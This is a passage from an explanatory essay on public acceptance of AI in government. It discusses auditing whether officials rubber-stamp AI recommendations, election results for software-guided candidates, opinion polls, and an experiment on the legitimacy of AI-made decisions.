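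Governments could make this dependence visible by publishing how often officials reject the AI's recommendations. A low rejection rate might mean that the advice is excellent or that officials approve it without reading it. To tell the difference, auditors could slip 50 deliberately faulty recommendations into the officials' ordinary work. Catching 45 would show that officials check recommendations before approving them. If they caught only 5, the AI would in practice be making the rules, and parliament could decide whether to allow that.

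### What people say when somebody asks them

Some voters have had the chance to elect something like an AI. Kayser-Bril describes two candidates who promised to let software guide them. Andrew Gray ran for the British parliament in northern England in 2023 and won 99 of about 36,000 votes, or 0.3%. Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2024 and won 327 of about 11,500, or 2.8%. Both were outsiders who would probably have lost without the software too, so these results are weak evidence of what voters think of AI.

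Opinion polls have found much more support. In a 2021 survey of 2,769 people in 11 countries, Spain's IE University asked about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving their seats to an AI with access to people's data. About 51% of the Europeans were in favour, including 66% of the Spanish respondents, while 69% of the British respondents were against. However, the question combined two proposals, so somebody who wanted fewer politicians but had no opinion about AI could easily have said yes.

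Trust in politicians also complicates more recent surveys. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation that runs the Global Dialogues series of international surveys, found in 2025 that many people trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. That may reflect a low opinion of representatives as much as a high opinion of chatbots. People also choose to use these chatbots for help with their own problems, whereas a government's AI would sometimes decide against them, for example by refusing them a licence or flooding their village. And citizens who distrust their politicians have reason to distrust an AI those politicians commission, as some Albanians evidently do.

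In 2020, the communication researchers Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich published an experiment with 572 participants about decisions in the European Union. Different participants considered decisions made by politicians alone, by an AI alone, or by politicians and an AI together. They then rated how far citizens could take part, how good the process was and how good the results would be.

Participants thought politicians alone left the most room for citizens to take part, but they rated the mixed arrangement about as highly on process and results. They tended to regard an AI that decided by itself as illegitimate. This suggests that people object less to AI in government than to AI deciding without a politician. Albania and the UAE now present their systems as closer to the mixed arrangement, with people making the final decisions.

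The experiment found no difference between the groups, but it may have missed a small one. If the three groups were about equal, each had roughly 190 people. With groups of that size, a yes-or-no question would usually be enough to detect a gap of 14 percentage points, but would often miss one of 5. The experiment also predates ChatGPT, and most participants had probably never talked with a capable AI. People who now use one every day might answer differently, in either direction.

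Neither the IE University survey nor Starke and Lünich's experiment measured attitudes toward an AI that sets rules separately from attitudes toward an AI that decides. The mixed arrangement does not test a rule-setting AI either, because politicians who decide together with an AI are not responding to rewards it designed. These studies therefore provide no good basis for claiming that citizens would find a rule-setting AI easier to accept.

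Researchers could test public acceptance directly, without much difficulty, by describing the same flood barrier, with the same cost and benefit, to four groups. In the first version an AI orders the barrier, in the second it sets the minister's reward, in the third it only advises her, and in the fourth there is no AI. They would need about 1,500 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of 5 percentage points. They should also ask about a barrier that participants oppose, because people who accept an AI that rewards ministers for decisions they favor may not accept one that rewards decisions they oppose.

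Even a clear majority for one version would only be evidence of acceptance, which Stone and Mittelstadt distinguish from legitimacy. A government could use that evidence to judge which proposal was more likely to survive a referendum, but it would still have to hold one. People could also come to support a system only after using it. Nearly a million interactions with Diella as a helpful chatbot may have made Albanians more comfortable with it, but asking it for a birth certificate was not a vote on who should award the country's contracts.
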